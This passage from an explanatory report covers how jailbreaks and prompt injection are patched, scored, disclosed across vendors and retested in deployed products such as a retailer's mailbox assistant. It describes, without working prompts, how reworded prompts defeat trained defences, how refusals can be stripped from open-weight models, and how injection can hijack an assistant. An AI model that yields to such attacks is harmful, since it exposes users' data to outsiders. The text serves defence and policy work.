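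When many products use a model on the provider's own servers, one repair can protect all of them at once, but it has to work on variations of the reported prompt as well. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and write that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. For instance, a provider could have a model write many variants of a reported prompt and train a classifier on them.

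Such rapid-response methods could shorten r considerably, but they may be less effective against people who set out to beat them. The defence that OpenAI apparently added to GPT-3.5 in 2023 became less effective when researchers reworded the prompts. Nasr and colleagues also got past all three defences they studied that relied on training against examples of attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers of open-weight models cannot patch the copies other companies run, because the developers no longer host the weights. If 20 of the 50 products ran on separate copies, 20 companies would each have to hear about the jailbreak, get a fix and install it, and some probably never would.

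For jailbreaks, slow repairs to these products may matter less than they seem to, because someone who wants forbidden content from an open-weight model can download the model and cheaply remove its tendency to refuse, without attacking any product. With prompt injection, however, an outsider who wants the retailer's mail has to attack the retailer's assistant, so an unrepaired weakness there remains just as useful.

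The retailer can rely for longer on a test of what its application allows than on a test of what the model refuses. If a tester confirms in January that the application rejects refunds above £50, a new way of persuading the model will not change that, because ordinary code enforces the limit. The result holds until someone changes the code or the account's permissions.

### Severity scores

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the provider has to decide how urgent it is. Security teams rank ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and several organisations want something similar for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic proposed an industry-wide framework on 30 June 2026, when it announced that Fable 5 was returning.

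Anthropic then published an early draft. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works for.
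- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for example if no repair is possible in the near term, but they cannot lower it.

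Publication alone can raise a jailbreak's severity score, even if the model stays the same. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability. If someone posts it online, it gets the maximum score.

The capability gain from a jailbreak can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, so a severity score also depends on when it is assigned.

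None of the four axes measures how many models, vendors or products are affected. This is defensible for jailbreaks, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one product that will give it, and others add little. A scale for prompt injection would need such a count, because every vulnerable product has its own potential victims.

0DIN, the company that pays for jailbreaks, does count models and vendors. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

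Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3Q)

V is the share of tested vendors affected, M the share of tested models affected, S the share of forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works, and Q the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%, scores 6.95. If it worked on only one of those vendors and one of those models, it would score 5.05. Products built on the same model count as one model, even if there are 50 of them.

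The two systems respond differently to the same events.

| Event | Anthropic's four axes | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret technique | Rises | No change |
| Ordinary tools become able to do the same thing | Falls, possibly to zero | No change |
| The technique turns out to work on another vendor's model | No change | Rises |
| Another company builds a product on an affected model | No change | No change |

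In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also proposed a CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). These criteria appear to correspond to the first three of Anthropic's axes.

### Disclosure across vendors

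When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to fix its own, but the person who finds the jailbreak may not be free to tell them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks do not clearly allow a finder to warn a second vendor. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement and explicitly allows reports to other vendors. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes.

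Large developers can share information about jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks among the things member firms may share, but only with each other. Its *Progress Update* adds that members can exchange "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks. The retailer and the tutoring firm would hear about a jailbreak this way only if their provider told them.

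Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish how they grade severity, accept reports all year round and share jailbreak data routinely. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would:

1. accept reports from users and outside researchers;
2. grade them on a common scale;
3. notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows time for a repair;
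4. help finders to publish after the embargo, and pay them from a fund that developers support.

The clearing house would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. These figures would help replace the invented values of λq and r in the illustrative model, although they would not include unreported jailbreaks. An operator could then roughly estimate how long a clean test result was likely to hold.

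This proposal is modeled on CERT/CC's work on software flaws. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's process. It depends on developers choosing to take part, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. A clearing house would also hold many working jailbreaks before anyone had fixed them, so a leak could be worse than one from a single company.

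### Testing again after release

Even without a clearing house, the retailer could keep the attacks from its January test and rerun them, along with any newly published techniques, whenever the provider changes the model or the retailer changes its prompt, tools or permissions. In the illustrative model, if each new technique has a 10% chance of working, a clean result has a 95% chance of still holding after a week and an 82% chance after a month.

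Repeating the evaluation matters most when the provider switches to a model from a new pretraining run, because the jailbreaks that work can differ between pretraining runs, as Chang and colleagues found. The retailer should also spend part of its budget on testers who adapt their attacks. Otherwise it could repeat the mistake Nasr and colleagues exposed and pass the same weak test every month.

Rules on what happens after release mostly concern the companies that develop models. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template safety framework based mainly on the code's chapter on safety and security. The template covers monitoring after release, updates to the developer's report on each model, and deadlines for reporting serious incidents,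 which vary with severity. It also provides for a review of the framework at least once a year, or whenever something material changes. METR cautions that the template, which also draws on California's SB-53 law, may not fully comply with the rules it is based on.

A yearly review examines the developer's procedures and would be far too slow as a test for new jailbreaks. Monitoring and updated model reports are more likely to reveal that an old test result no longer holds. All these duties fall on the model's developer. The retailer wrote the system prompt and gave the assistant access to its mailbox, but the code does not require the retailer to retest the assistant when someone publishes a new jailbreak.
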